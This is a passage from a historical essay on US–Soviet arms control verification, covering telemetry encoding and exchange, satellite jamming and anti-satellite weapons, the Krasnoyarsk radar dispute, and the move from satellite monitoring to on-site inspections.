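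The Soviet Union could also avoid the argument by not broadcasting telemetry at all. According to Robinson, it was developing what American officials called a "tape bucket", a capsule that would record the data on board, drop from the missile and parachute to the ground. Robinson reported that the draft treaty did not specifically rule this out. The words "deliberate denial" might have covered it, but it would have been awkward to object to a missile that transmitted no data under a rule about how data is transmitted.

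### The findings of 1984 and 1985

In a January 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration found that the Soviet Union had broken the rule by encoding telemetry from new missiles to deliberately impede verification (Reagan Library, 1984). Because the Senate never ratified SALT II, the administration distinguished between legal and political obligations. Until 1981, when Washington made clear that it would not ratify, both countries had a legal duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty they had signed. After that, each had only a political commitment. The administration found that Soviet encoding had violated both obligations.

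The main example was a new missile, the SS-X-25. The administration called it only a "probable" violation of the limit of one new type, because the evidence was somewhat ambiguous. The Soviet Union maintained that the missile was not a prohibited new type. The administration answered that, if so, the missile broke another rule, which required the warhead section of an existing type of single-warhead missile to make up at least half the throw-weight. It based this claim on "the one test for which data are available". The Heritage Foundation, arguing in *Violating SALT* (1984) that the Soviet Union was violating its agreements, wrote that more than 90 percent of SS-X-25 test data was in code, but gave no source for the number.

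The two findings are consistent, since encoding would explain why the evidence about the missile was weak. A year later, in the message kept by the Reagan Library (1985), the administration repeated its finding on encoding but dropped the word "probably" and declared the SS-X-25 a violation. A year's delay in reaching a conclusion about a new missile is a real obstacle to verification, though Moscow could argue that the administration's new certainty showed the encoding had not impeded it. Outsiders could not check the administration's judgment because it published neither the channels it had lost nor the data it had.

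The American documents contain little of the Soviet reply. They record that Moscow had said it would abide by SALT II, that it disputed the classification of the SS-X-25, and that it had neither given a satisfactory explanation nor stopped encoding telemetry. In 1986 Reagan abandoned SALT II and gave encoding as one of his reasons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### Handing over the recordings

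Article X of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, changed the rules by requiring a side testing a missile to broadcast all the telemetry from the flight. With narrow exceptions, it explicitly banned encoding, jamming, narrow radio beams and recoverable capsules such as the tape bucket. The testing side then had to give the other side tapes of everything it had broadcast.

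Within 65 days of a test, according to the copy of the telemetry protocol published by FAS, it also had to describe the format of the data: how many bits made up a word, how many words made up a frame (the repeating block in which the measurements are arranged), and where each item was. American analysts had been working this out by deduction since the 1950s. Another text of telemetry rules from FAS also requires the formulas for converting the numbers into physical quantities, but only for data needed to determine listed facts, such as when the stages separated. Such a list settles the question that SALT II had avoided, and since it applies to both sides, neither has to admit which items it could already read.

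| | SALT II (1979) | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Allowed unless it impedes verification | Banned, with narrow exceptions | No general ban |
| Recordings | None owed | Owed after each flight test | Owed for at most five launches a year |
| Who must identify the missing data | The side that complains | Nobody, since all broadcast data are due | Nobody, for the launches exchanged |

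The Diplomat (2025), which favors a telemetry exchange between the United States and China, traces such exchanges to the SALT talks. The problem of encoded telemetry arose during SALT, but neither SALT agreement required either side to hand over recordings.

A side that must supply data can omit or alter some of it. The other side's receivers help prevent this, because a forger would have to match the tape to whatever the other side had recorded of the broadcast, without knowing which parts those were. The uncertainty that Graybeal valued as a deterrent to cheating therefore also protects the exchange, provided the listening side keeps its stations running. It does not help with measurements that nobody took. START I let the testing side choose what to measure, although engineers who chose not to measure fuel flow, for example, would also lack that data themselves.

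New START, signed in 2010, kept the exchange of telemetry but reduced it to an equal number of launches on each side, up to five a year. The country conducting the launches chose which ones to share, so a country that tested eight missiles could hand over recordings of five familiar ones and withhold those of three with a new design. This mattered less than it would have under SALT II, because New START did not limit throw-weight or new types, and neither side needed telemetry to check the limits it did contain. The annex published by the Department of Defense still required the recordings to work on playback equipment that the supplier had already demonstrated, and to come with a summary that included the missile type, launch date and recording speed.

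Countries can also stop supplying data when relations break down. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and that June the United States stopped providing telemetry from its launches. Each country could still intercept telemetry from the other's tests, but neither had made a general promise to keep its telemetry readable.

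## Lasers, jamming and anti-satellite weapons

When a country encodes its telemetry, the other side's receivers still work but record nothing useful. Jamming those receivers or blinding a camera would break a different promise in the 1972 agreements, which was not to interfere with national technical means. At least twice, American officials suspected the Soviet Union of breaking that promise. They attributed the first case to burning gas and called the second only a possible violation.

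### The flash of October 1975

On 18 October 1975, an American satellite about 36,000 kilometers above the Indian Ocean detected a flash 1,000 times brighter than the launch of a long-range Soviet missile. Its infrared sensors then blacked out. The satellite was designed to warn of a nuclear attack, and some American experts suspected that a ground-based Soviet laser had deliberately blinded it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US laser mirrors to Moscow*.

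The government concluded that several large fires from broken Soviet natural gas pipelines had caused this and similar events that year. In the 1979 compliance report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published, the State Department wrote that the events involved no questionable Soviet activity and had not affected American monitoring capabilities. The claim about monitoring is hard to reconcile with a blackout, unless the sensors recovered quickly or the department meant only the monitoring of arms agreements. Some people who knew about the incidents did not accept the official explanation, according to The Space Review's *Smashing RORSATs*.

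The State Department did not give the analysis behind its conclusion, but analysts had good ways to tell a fire from a laser. A burning pipeline shines in every direction and leaves scorched ground that a camera satellite can photograph. A laser beam that spreads by ten millionths of a radian is only about 360 meters wide at 36,000 kilometers, so a second satellite elsewhere would detect a fire but not the beam. The flash's brightness is much weaker evidence, because even a weak laser can look brighter than a large fire if it points straight at the sensor.

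The NRO wanted its satellites to help answer such questions. Its October 1976 plan for protecting them, described in The Space Review's *Battle for the heavens*, included basic laser-attack sensors for HEXAGON and for KENNEN, a new satellite that would transmit its pictures instead of dropping film. A fuller set of sensors would follow, to "reduce ambiguities". Later satellites also went blind, one in late 1982, and officials attributed those cases to reflected sunlight.

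Even if a Soviet laser had caused the flash, Moscow could have argued that a warning satellite was not a means of verification. The United States could have replied that a sensor that detects an attack also detects missile tests. The National Reconnaissance Office's *USSR Countermeasures to SALT Verification and Warning* treats the distinction between verification and warning as essential to determining what the agreements protected. Warning systems had some protection under a separate 1971 agreement on preventing accidental war. *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, points out that the 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with these systems.

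### Jamming during missile tests

In early June 1984, *The Washington Times* reported that the Soviet Union was jamming the American satellites that listened to its missile tests. The newspaper's *Pentagon refuses to deny report on Soviet jamming* (1984) reported that a Pentagon spokesman would neither confirm nor deny this because the information was classified. On 20 June, a House committee asked Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, about the jamming. He replied, "There has been activity of the kind that you suggest."

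Perle declined to elaborate, so most of the details in *Defense Aide Confirms U.S. Satellites Jammed* (Andrews, 1984) came from unnamed officials. They said the jamming had begun after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, was electronically precise, and happened only during missile flight tests. The targets included RHYOLITE, the high-orbit listening satellite. Two Americans, Christopher Boyce and Andrew Daulton Lee, had reportedly given the Soviet Union technical data on it in 1977, and the officials could not say why Moscow had waited so long to use the data.

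The same officials said that Soviet jammers had also attacked three radars that tracked warheads descending toward Kamchatka: one on a ship, one on an aircraft and one in the Aleutian Islands. The Pentagon had not confirmed this. The island radar was evidently the one on Shemya, which the Soviet Union had questioned in 1975 as a possible missile-defense radar. In 1979 the State Department publicly listed verification among the Shemya radar's uses, which would have made jamming it hard to defend.

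The published evidence was thin, because the newspaper reports contained no frequencies, recordings or test dates. The timing suggests that the jamming was deliberate, but many of a test range's own transmitters also operate during a flight, so accidental interference could occur at the same times. Precision is better evidence of intent, if the officials meant that the jamming signal closely matched the signals the receivers were set to pick up. Perle's testimony is good evidence that some interference occurred, because he had access to the classified reports and spoke on the record.

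Some of those who publicized the allegation also wanted Congress to allow a test of an American anti-satellite weapon (ASAT). The House had voted on 23 May to stop the Defense Department from testing it in space, and the Heritage Foundation argued on 8 June that the jamming showed why the test should go ahead. This motive is a reason to want more than anonymous confirmation, though it does not make the allegation false.

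Perle said the jamming was possibly a violation. He said the agreements allowed a country to interfere with a satellite as long as the interference did not block information relevant to the agreements' provisions, and that Soviet concealment made it difficult to prove the blocked information was relevant. Neither SALT agreement limited missile accuracy, so on this reading the Soviet Union could jam a receiver while a missile was transmitting data on its accuracy.

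The text also supports a broader reading, because Article XII protects the means of verification themselves, whatever they are recording at a given moment. The difference matters a great deal for jamming, which can last for 20 minutes and then stop, but it matters little if someone destroys a satellite, because the satellite can then no longer collect relevant information either.

According to Andrews's sources, the jamming was meant to keep the United States from recording encoded telemetry that it might later decode. It could also have hidden a missile's speed, which analysts could follow from the changing frequency of even an encoded signal. If so, jamming impeded verification more than encoding did.

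### American lasers and Soviet satellites

The United States later faced a similar accusation. In October 1991 the Los Angeles Times article *Despite Thaw, U.S. Continues ‘Hosing’ of Soviet Satellites* reported that American lasers in Hawaii and New Mexico were illuminating Soviet satellites, especially those meant to observe missile launches from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Air Force officials called these "mild hosings" and said the lasers only measured the satellites' distance.

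Angelo Codevilla, a former Senate Intelligence Committee staff member, said the purpose was to disrupt the satellites' infrared equipment, which he considered a violation of the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons. He also said the United States was responding to much more severe Soviet attacks on American satellites, which had begun in the mid-1970s. Richard Freeman, a former vice president of Hughes Aircraft, said attempts at the New Mexico site to damage Soviet satellites had failed only because the equipment was too weak.

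Outside observers have difficulty telling the two explanations apart, because a range-finding laser works by timing the beam's reflection from the satellite, and the same beam can dazzle a sensor that happens to be pointed toward the laser.

The legal position was also weaker than Codevilla suggested. By 1991 the Interim Agreement had lapsed, the United States had abandoned SALT II, and START I was signed but not yet in force. The ABM Treaty still applied, but on Perle's narrow reading it would have protected a satellite watching a launch only if the launch was related to missile defense. That reading had made it hard to accuse Moscow in 1984, and under it the United States could also have interfered with some satellite observation without violating the treaty.

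### Weapons the agreements allowed

The duty did not prohibit either country from developing anti-satellite weapons, and both had tested them before 1972. In 1959 a missile launched from an American bomber passed within 20 miles of an American satellite, according to *ASAT Arms Control*, and from 1963 the United States kept nuclear-armed interceptors on Pacific islands. Between 1968 and 1971 the Soviet Union tested a weapon that entered orbit, maneuvered close to its target and exploded, showering the target with fragments.

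The Soviet Union resumed anti-satellite tests in February 1976, firing at its own satellites. In its 1979 report, the State Department accepted that developing the weapon was lawful and added that the Soviet Union had not used it against American means of verification.

The tests worried the White House, whether or not they were lawful. In April 1976 Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, told President Ford that the weapon could probably stop American photographic reconnaissance for periods that could last years (Scowcroft (1976), in *Soviet Anti-Satellite Capability*). By then the United States had no working anti-satellite weapon of its own. In July Scowcroft explained that this was partly because officials had thought that preparing to attack satellites would be contrary to "the spirit if not the letter" of the SALT protection (Scowcroft (1976), in *U.S. Anti-Satellite Capability*).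 They had also believed, wrongly, that Moscow was not pursuing such a weapon aggressively, and that the United States had more to lose from a contest in space.

The Soviet tests disproved the belief about Moscow's intentions, but the United States still depended more on satellites than the Soviet Union did. Scowcroft's technical advisers had concluded in April that an American anti-satellite weapon would not protect American satellites. They wanted one to destroy the Soviet satellites that located American warships and passed their positions to Soviet ships and submarines armed with long-range missiles. In December, Scowcroft passed on their proposal for a weapon that could attack six to ten satellites in low orbit in a week (*U.S. Anti-Satellite Capabilities*, 1976). Ford approved an American program on 18 January 1977, two days before he left office.

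The 1972 agreements did not limit surface warships, so satellites that tracked them were probably not national technical means of verification. The United States could therefore plan to destroy those satellites without planning to break its promise. But the advisers also listed Soviet photographic satellites, the main Soviet means of checking the agreements, as possible targets.

Verification satellites were also becoming more useful in war. In its 1976 plan, the NRO placed HEXAGON and GAMBIT among its least critical systems because their film reached the ground too slowly to help much in a crisis. The film was still good enough for counting silos, but an enemy had little military reason to attack the satellites. KENNEN, which the plan placed among the most critical systems, could count silos and also show where forces were moving that day, which made it a valuable target as well as a means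 of verification.

### For and against a ban on the weapons

President Carter continued the anti-satellite weapons program but also proposed talks on limiting such weapons. American and Soviet delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, then in Bern and Vienna in 1979. The talks stopped that June for further study at home and never produced a treaty.

The argument for banning anti-satellite weapons is that a promise not to interfere is weak protection from a weapon that is ready to fire. A forbidden silo takes months to build, which gives the other side time to find it and complain, but an attack on a satellite may take hours. The attack also destroys equipment the victim would use to detect later violations, which makes it easier for the attacker to break other promises.

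An ASAT ban would also have supported the ABM Treaty. An interceptor that can hit a satellite may, with some improvement, be able to hit a missile warhead, so a government could develop a forbidden missile defense and describe the tests as ASAT tests. The treaty covered an ASAT only if it could counter strategic missiles, and *ASAT Arms Control* notes that the treaty did not make clear how to judge this.

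Kenneth Adelman, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), argued against a ban in a draft letter to Congress, the *ACDA Draft Report on H.J. Res. 87 H.J. Res. 98* (1984). The Soviet interceptor was fairly small and flew on a rocket that also launched other payloads. The United States did not know how many interceptors existed, so Moscow could hide some, and even if it destroyed them all, it could quickly build more. Sometimes it would be hard even to tell whether a satellite had been attacked.

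Adelman's best point was that American security depended on only a few satellites, so small-scale cheating could do disproportionate harm. Ten hidden silos would have added about 0.6 percent to the 1,618 Soviet launchers counted in 1972. Suppose instead that the Soviet Union hid ten interceptors, each of which worked half the time, and fired two at each of the five important American satellites within reach. It would have a 75 percent chance of destroying each satellite, and would destroy nearly four of the five on average.

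It was also unclear which weapons a ban would cover. The ABM Treaty allowed the Soviet Union 100 interceptors around Moscow, and these could attack satellites passing overhead. The administration also wanted to be able to destroy Soviet satellites that helped target American forces. In a March 1984 letter to Congress, Reagan cited these satellites as one reason he thought formal negotiations would not yet be productive (Reagan Library, 1984).

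These objections are much stronger against a ban on owning ASATs than against a ban on testing them. A test in orbit is hard to hide, unlike an interceptor in a warehouse, and few commanders would rely on a weapon they could not test. In 1984, however, a test ban would have favored the Soviet Union, which had tested its interceptor at least 18 times by the Heritage Foundation's count, while the new American weapon had not yet been tested against an object in space. Two years later the White House still argued that the United States needed the weapon to offset a "Soviet monopoly", according to the Reagan Library (1986).

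A test ban in the early 1970s might have been easier to accept, since the Soviet weapon was less mature and the United States was retiring its own. Without a ban, each side had to rely on the other's restraint and on making its own satellites harder to attack. The NRO's options included maneuvering to evade interceptors, jamming their homing sensors, hardening satellites against lasers and launching more satellites. All of these cost money, and a satellite that burned fuel to dodge an interceptor might take fewer pictures or have a shorter life.

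### How long the promise lasts

The 1972 promise was binding only under the two agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, repeated it in a series of treaties, and each version lasted only as long as the treaty that contained it.

| Agreement | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | 1972–2002 |
| Interim Agreement | 1972 | 1972–1977 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, limiting underground nuclear weapon tests | 1974 | Since 1990, renewed every five years |
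| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1976 | Since 1990, renewed every five years |
| SALT II | 1979 | Never |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | 1988–2019 |
| START I | 1991 | 1994–2009 |
| New START | 2010 | 2011 to 5 February 2026 |

The two treaties on nuclear explosions, which took effect on 11 December 1990, are the ones still in force. Under the text reproduced by the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the 1976 treaty renews for five years at a time unless one side gives six months' notice, and neither side may end it while the 1974 treaty remains in force. Unless one government has given notice, the latest five-year period began in December 2025.

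Article IV of the 1976 treaty repeats the non-interference duty almost word for word and extends it to the on-site access the treaty provides, but it does not ban concealment. The treaty protects only the means of checking its own limits, such as seismic stations and satellites that watch for explosions. Destroying a photographic satellite that regularly passes over test areas would probably violate it, but jamming a satellite recording missile telemetry probably would not, since the treaty does not limit missiles.

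New START's commitment not to interfere with the satellites that watched missiles, submarines and bombers ended when the treaty expired, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026). Russia had offered in September 2025 to observe the treaty's central numerical limits for another year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Even if the United States had accepted, the terms of the offer would not have renewed the protection for satellites.

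The United States let New START expire without responding to the offer (Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Days later, Russia said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did (Wolf (2026), in *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*). President Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty, but the two countries were not negotiating one that February, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, had told delegates in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was inappropriate, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported.

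CFR lists a renewed promise not to interfere among the priorities for any new talks, and warns that analysts could now mistake a blinded warning satellite for the start of an attack. The flash of 1975 shows how this could happen. A gas fire blinded a warning satellite, and some experts suspected a laser even though the Soviet Union had promised not to interfere three years earlier. American analysts resolved the suspicion themselves, but if they had been less sure, they could have asked Soviet officials about it in the SCC. The 1976 treaty has a similar commission, which can discuss unintended interference, but only interference with the means of checking that treaty.

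### Whether the duty binds China

China signed none of these agreements, and a treaty generally binds only the countries that join it. The duty could still apply to China if it had become customary international law, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. A government that leaves foreign satellites alone only because it fears retaliation does not help to create such a rule.

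Supporters of a customary duty of non-interference can point out that the two largest space powers kept writing it into treaties from 1972 to 2010. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty extended the promise to other states. China signed the 1996 treaty, which suggests that it did not object to the principle, but it has not ratified the treaty, which is not in force. China destroyed a satellite in a 2007 weapon test, but the satellite was its own.

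The repetition of the duty can also be read as evidence against a general rule, because the United States and the Soviet Union would have had less reason to negotiate it again each time if they had thought it bound them anyway. Their conduct is poor evidence for one too, because each faced credible accusations of jamming or dazzling the other's satellites. Governments also kept much of this activity secret, and a state can hardly show that it regards a practice as illegal if it will not discuss it.

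It is also unclear what a customary form of the duty would protect. The treaty duty covers equipment being used to check compliance with a particular agreement. The United States has no agreement limiting Chinese missiles, so an American satellite photographing Chinese silos is not being used to verify one. A customary rule would protect that satellite only if it covered reconnaissance in general, which is considerably more than the Soviet Union promised in 1972.

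China has other obligations under the United Nations Charter, which prohibits the use of force except in cases such as self-defense, and the Outer Space Treaty, which requires consultation before activities that could cause harmful interference with another country's peaceful use of space. Destroying an American satellite in peacetime would be very hard to reconcile with these rules, whether or not a customary duty exists. A customary duty would therefore add most in cases of brief jamming or dazzling, but state practice supports it least in those cases.

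## What unilateral monitoring detected, and why inspections were added

The promise not to interfere with satellites would have been of little use if satellites could not detect violations. Two suspected violations of the 1972 agreements are a fair test of this. In 1973 American analysts saw new Soviet silos that might have been forbidden missile launchers, and in 1983 they found a very large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The silos turned out to be legal and the radar illegal.

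To deal with a violation, a government has to see the object, identify its purpose, prove to others that it breaches the agreement, and obtain a remedy. Sidney Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979 that intelligence agencies did the monitoring, while policymakers judged compliance and chose how to respond. Satellites help a government see the object, but how much they help with the other steps depends on the agreement's wording and on what the other side will admit.

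### The silos of 1973

The Soviet Union was building new silos at a number of its launch sites, and they differed in design from the missile silos already there. If they were for missiles, the Soviet Union was violating the Interim Agreement's freeze on launchers almost immediately. Graybeal ranked this second in importance among the eight questions the United States raised in the SCC.

The Soviet side answered that the silos were launch-control posts, hardened underground rooms from which crews fire nearby missiles. This was plausible, but a government hiding launchers would have said the same. Both kinds of silo start as a deep hole and look different only later in construction. A launcher needs loading equipment and an opening wide enough for a missile, while a control post needs communications and a crew entrance.

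After further discussions and a review of the intelligence, the United States closed the case in early 1977 because it had concluded that the Soviet Union was using the silos for launch control. The State Department credited both the talks and the new intelligence but did not explain how much each contributed. Its finding did not address whether the silos could ever hold a missile, and the department said the United States would continue monitoring them.

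Satellites detected the silos while they were still under construction, but establishing that they were not meant for missiles took almost four years and some Soviet help. Confirming a violation might have been quicker, because one photograph of a missile being loaded into a silo would have been enough proof. No single photograph could rule out that missiles would be installed later.

### Finding the radar

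American analysts identified the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, when it was about half built. To estimate when construction had begun, they compared it with similar radars they had tracked from an earlier stage. Its transmitter was as far along as one at Pechora had been after about two and a half years, and one at Sary Shagan after about two. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) concluded that construction had probably taken two to two and a half years so far, which puts the start in about 1981.

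The method assumes that Soviet crews worked at a similar pace everywhere, which was not quite true, since the radar's receiver was 6 to 12 months behind its predecessors. But the date fits what historians later learned, that the Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan to modernize its early-warning network (Podvig 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*).

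The satellites had missed a huge construction project for about two years. The receiver building was to be 86 meters high and 95 meters long, so camera resolution was hardly the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributed the delay to cloud and the long Arctic night. Cloud certainly interfered, since it hid the receiver building in the first photograph that showed the transmitter. The Arctic night is a poor explanation, because the site is at about 58 degrees north, roughly the latitude of northern Scotland, and has daylight every day of the year.

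Cloud alone is also a weak explanation. If a satellite had photographed the site every month with an even chance of a clear view, the chance of missing the radar for 24 months would have been about one in 17 million. More likely, the satellites rarely photographed that stretch of forest, or analysts were not searching the pictures for a radar. The ABM Treaty gave analysts some reason not to look for one there, since it allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of the country.

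The discovery still came well before the radar could work. The center's analysts expected the outside of the buildings to be finished by 1986, so the United States had lost about half the warning that such slow construction could give. This mattered because the treaty restricted large radars partly to preserve that warning. A 1988 White House paper attached to *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* reported that most officials thought the work already done at Krasnoyarsk had eroded the warning time.

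### What the radar was for

The treaty required new early-warning radars to be located along a country's periphery and face outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 760 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across 4,600 kilometers of Soviet territory. Analysts could measure these distances and the radar's orientation from photographs and maps.

These measurements would have settled the matter if Agreed Statement F had not allowed large radars anywhere for tracking objects in space. Soviet officials said this radar would track satellites, so the United States had to show its purpose as well as its location.

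The tilt of the antennas was one clue to the radar's purpose. They pointed 20 degrees above the horizon, like those on the other new Soviet early-warning radars, an angle suited to detecting missiles as they come up over the horizon. The older Soviet radars that mainly tracked satellites used several antennas, at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, to cover the whole sky. The direction the radar faced was another clue, because it filled a gap in the Soviet early-warning network.

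The radar would also have been bad at tracking satellites, the job Moscow claimed for it. *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the instructions for the US delegation to a 1988 review of the treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, pointed out that satellites in medium and high orbits would seldom cross the radar's field of view. It could not follow Soviet spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed, and other Soviet radars were better placed to track satellites. It is hard to believe that a mistake in designing a satellite tracker would happen to produce an early-warning radar aimed at the gap in the Soviet network.

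The case was weaker for a more alarming purpose, "battle management", which means tracking incoming warheads and directing interceptors toward them. Twenty senators argued in 1988 that the inland site reduced warning time by at least six minutes, which made sense if the radar was meant to defend the nearby missile bases. Robert Gates of the CIA said analysts disagreed about how well such radars suited battle management, according to *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*. According to the American delegation's own instructions, physical features seen by national technical means gave "only ambiguous conclusions" about whether a radar was for missile defense or early warning.

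The Soviet Union may have chosen the inland site to save money. An administration official told the Los Angeles Times that Moscow could have complied with the treaty by building on the periphery at somewhat higher cost. If that was the motive, the radar was evidence that Moscow gave the treaty a low priority, not that it was preparing a nationwide defense. Either way, an early-warning radar at that site violated the treaty, even if it could do nothing else.

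### Four hours inside

On 5 September 1987 Soviet officials let three American congressmen, four congressional staff members and two scientists into the site. In four hours, the visitors saw several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter building, took about 1,000 photographs and collected concrete samples to take home. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), they described the construction as shoddy, at least two years from completion and not hardened against a nuclear blast.

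The lack of hardening was useful evidence against battle management, since a radar meant to direct a defense during a nuclear attack should be able to survive the start of it. The visit changed little on the question of early warning. The delegation said that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", apparently because it was unfinished. But its most knowledgeable member, Anthony Battista of the House Armed Services Committee staff, thought early warning was the radar's most likely purpose, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Radar enigma*. His view supported the administration's legal case. The administration reported that December that the visit had "in no way" changed its assessment (Reagan (1987), in *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives and the President*).

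An inspector would have been more useful a few weeks later, when someone inside the building could have quickly checked whether work had stopped. On 23 October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told the US secretary of state that construction would stop for a year. The remaining work was indoors, so the administration said it would be difficult to tell whether it had really stopped. By the following summer American officials had noticed a slowdown and had "some evidence" of a halt.

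### From proof to remedy

Congress was convinced before the visit. The Senate voted 93 to 2 in February 1987 for a resolution calling the radar a clear violation, and the House agreed by 416 to 0 in May. The photographs were secret, but the radar's location was undisputed and the rule about location was easy to explain.

Moscow was harder to persuade, although it probably had the evidence. In an internal note of December 1986, at least one Soviet official had conceded the violation for the same reason the Americans gave, that the antenna faced inland. In public, Soviet officials continued to claim that the radar was for tracking satellites and accused the United States of violating the treaty with its own radars in Greenland and England.

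The Reagan administration wanted the Soviet Union to demolish the radar's two buildings and blow up their foundations. It considered declaring the radar a "material breach", a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend some or all of the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed the declaration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. No agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, so the declaration would have implied a threat that nobody planned to carry out. The administration had better leverage in refusing to conclude START until Moscow dealt with the radar.

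In July 1988 the Soviet Union offered to dismantle the radar but still denied that it was a violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. On 23 October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" of the ABM Treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported him saying that the leadership had taken four years to sort the matter out, and that the Soviet Union had spent those years defending the treaty. His second point suggests one reason for the admission. Moscow wanted the treaty to restrain American work on missile defense, and it was awkward to demand strict compliance while building the radar.

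| Step | Launch-control silos | Krasnoyarsk radar |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the object | NTM alone, during construction | NTM alone, about two years late |
| Identifying its purpose | NTM and Soviet explanations, over almost four years | NTM alone for early warning; battle management stayed in dispute |
| Proving a breach to others | Not needed | NTM were enough for Congress, but Moscow denied the breach until 1989 |
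| Obtaining a remedy | Not needed | Needed diplomatic pressure and a change in Soviet policy |

Some remedies took months rather than six years. By early 1976 the Soviet Union was supposed to have dismantled 51 old launchers to make room for new submarine missiles, and American analysts saw that it was behind. Before the United States could complain, the Soviet side admitted that 41 were unfinished. It promised to finish dismantling them by 1 June and to begin no more sea trials of replacement submarines until then, and it kept both promises. Nobody disputed what the launchers were or what the rule required, and Moscow lost far less by giving up obsolete launchers than it would have by giving up a new radar.

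### Why the next treaties needed inspectors

The United States had wanted some inspections from the start. *Breakout Warning* (Perry, 1977), a RAND report for the US arms control agency, describes how the National Security Council agreed in August 1968 to rely on national technical means but still told American negotiators to seek inspections where satellite evidence was ambiguous. In 1970 the Soviet side would discuss only a clause that let either country request an inspection and the other refuse it. The Soviets' main objection was that an inspector with a right to visit suspicious places could call any place suspicious.

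The weapons then changed in ways that made satellites less useful. Perry estimated that a new ICBM took four to eight years to develop and deploy, and expected mobile ICBMs and cruise missiles to take less time and need little digging. Satellites could not observe much of the development, production and training that came before deployment. He also pointed out that a third stage would turn the SS-20, a mobile Soviet intermediate-range missile, into an intercontinental one. He thought a proper review might well find that national technical means were no longer entirely adequate, and that new agreements would then probably need on-site inspection.

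The INF Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including those in storage. Satellites can count silos but not missiles in a warehouse, so each side had to declare how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors checked these declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed, and could return to listed sites at short notice for 13 years.

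At a plant in Votkinsk, the Soviet Union assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the 1987 INF Treaty allowed. One stage of the SS-25 looked much like a stage of the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and satellite images could not show which missile was in a closed railcar leaving the plant. The treaty therefore let American inspectors live near the plant and check outgoing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

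START I, signed in 1991, limited warheads as well as missiles and launchers. Each side declared how many warheads each type of missile carried. Photographs of a closed silo could not confirm this number, however many were taken, so the treaty let the other side check a sample of individual missiles, which it chose, up to ten times a year. If one missile in 20 carried too many warheads and inspectors chose at random, the probability that ten inspections would miss every overloaded missile was 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Over five years, with 50 inspections, it fell to about 8 percent.

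The inspections would not have been possible without a change in Soviet policy under Gorbachev. The Soviet Union agreed at Stockholm in 1986 to inspections of military exercises, and by late 1987 it had admitted inspectors twice. In December 1987 it also let American officials examine disputed radar equipment at Gomel, in what is now Belarus. Neither that visit nor the earlier Krasnoyarsk tour changed the American finding of a violation, but both would have been hard to imagine ten years earlier. The new treaties also partly met the old Soviet objection by limiting most inspections to listed places.

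### How inspectors and satellites helped each other

Inspectors can look under roofs, which satellites cannot do, but only at places where the treaty allows a visit. Satellites can search the rest of the country. A government that wanted to keep banned missiles could leave them at a listed site, where inspectors might arrive at short notice, or build a secret site, where a satellite might notice the roads, fences and missile vehicles.

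The declarations made photographs easier to interpret. In 1973 analysts saw a silo and spent years finding out what it was for. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so once the last of them was gone, a photograph of one in the field would have been enough to show a violation. Satellites could also watch the fence at Votkinsk for signs of a second exit that inspectors at the gate might not see.

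For up to three years under the INF Treaty, either side could ask the other to open the roofs of its garages for mobile ICBMs and bring the missiles into view of satellites, and the other side had six hours to comply. The 1972 agreements had not required such displays. START I continued them and also required each side to leave certain dismantled weapons visible to satellites, so that inspectors did not have to watch every one.

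Inspections also had limits. The 1985 Los Angeles Times article noted that inspectors can be sure weapons are absent only while they are there. Satellites could observe a site again after the inspectors had left, and were also useful for deciding where to send them next.

### Violations nobody saw

Whether national technical means were adequate for the 1972 limits depends partly on the limit. The record on missile silos is good. American analysts noticed the unusual silos of 1973 during construction and the unfinished dismantling of 1976 in time to respond. No hidden Soviet silo field has come to light since, even though inspectors later visited Soviet missile bases and many officials spoke freely after 1991. Even Kenneth Adelman, who was usually pessimistic about verification, said in 1985 that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security.

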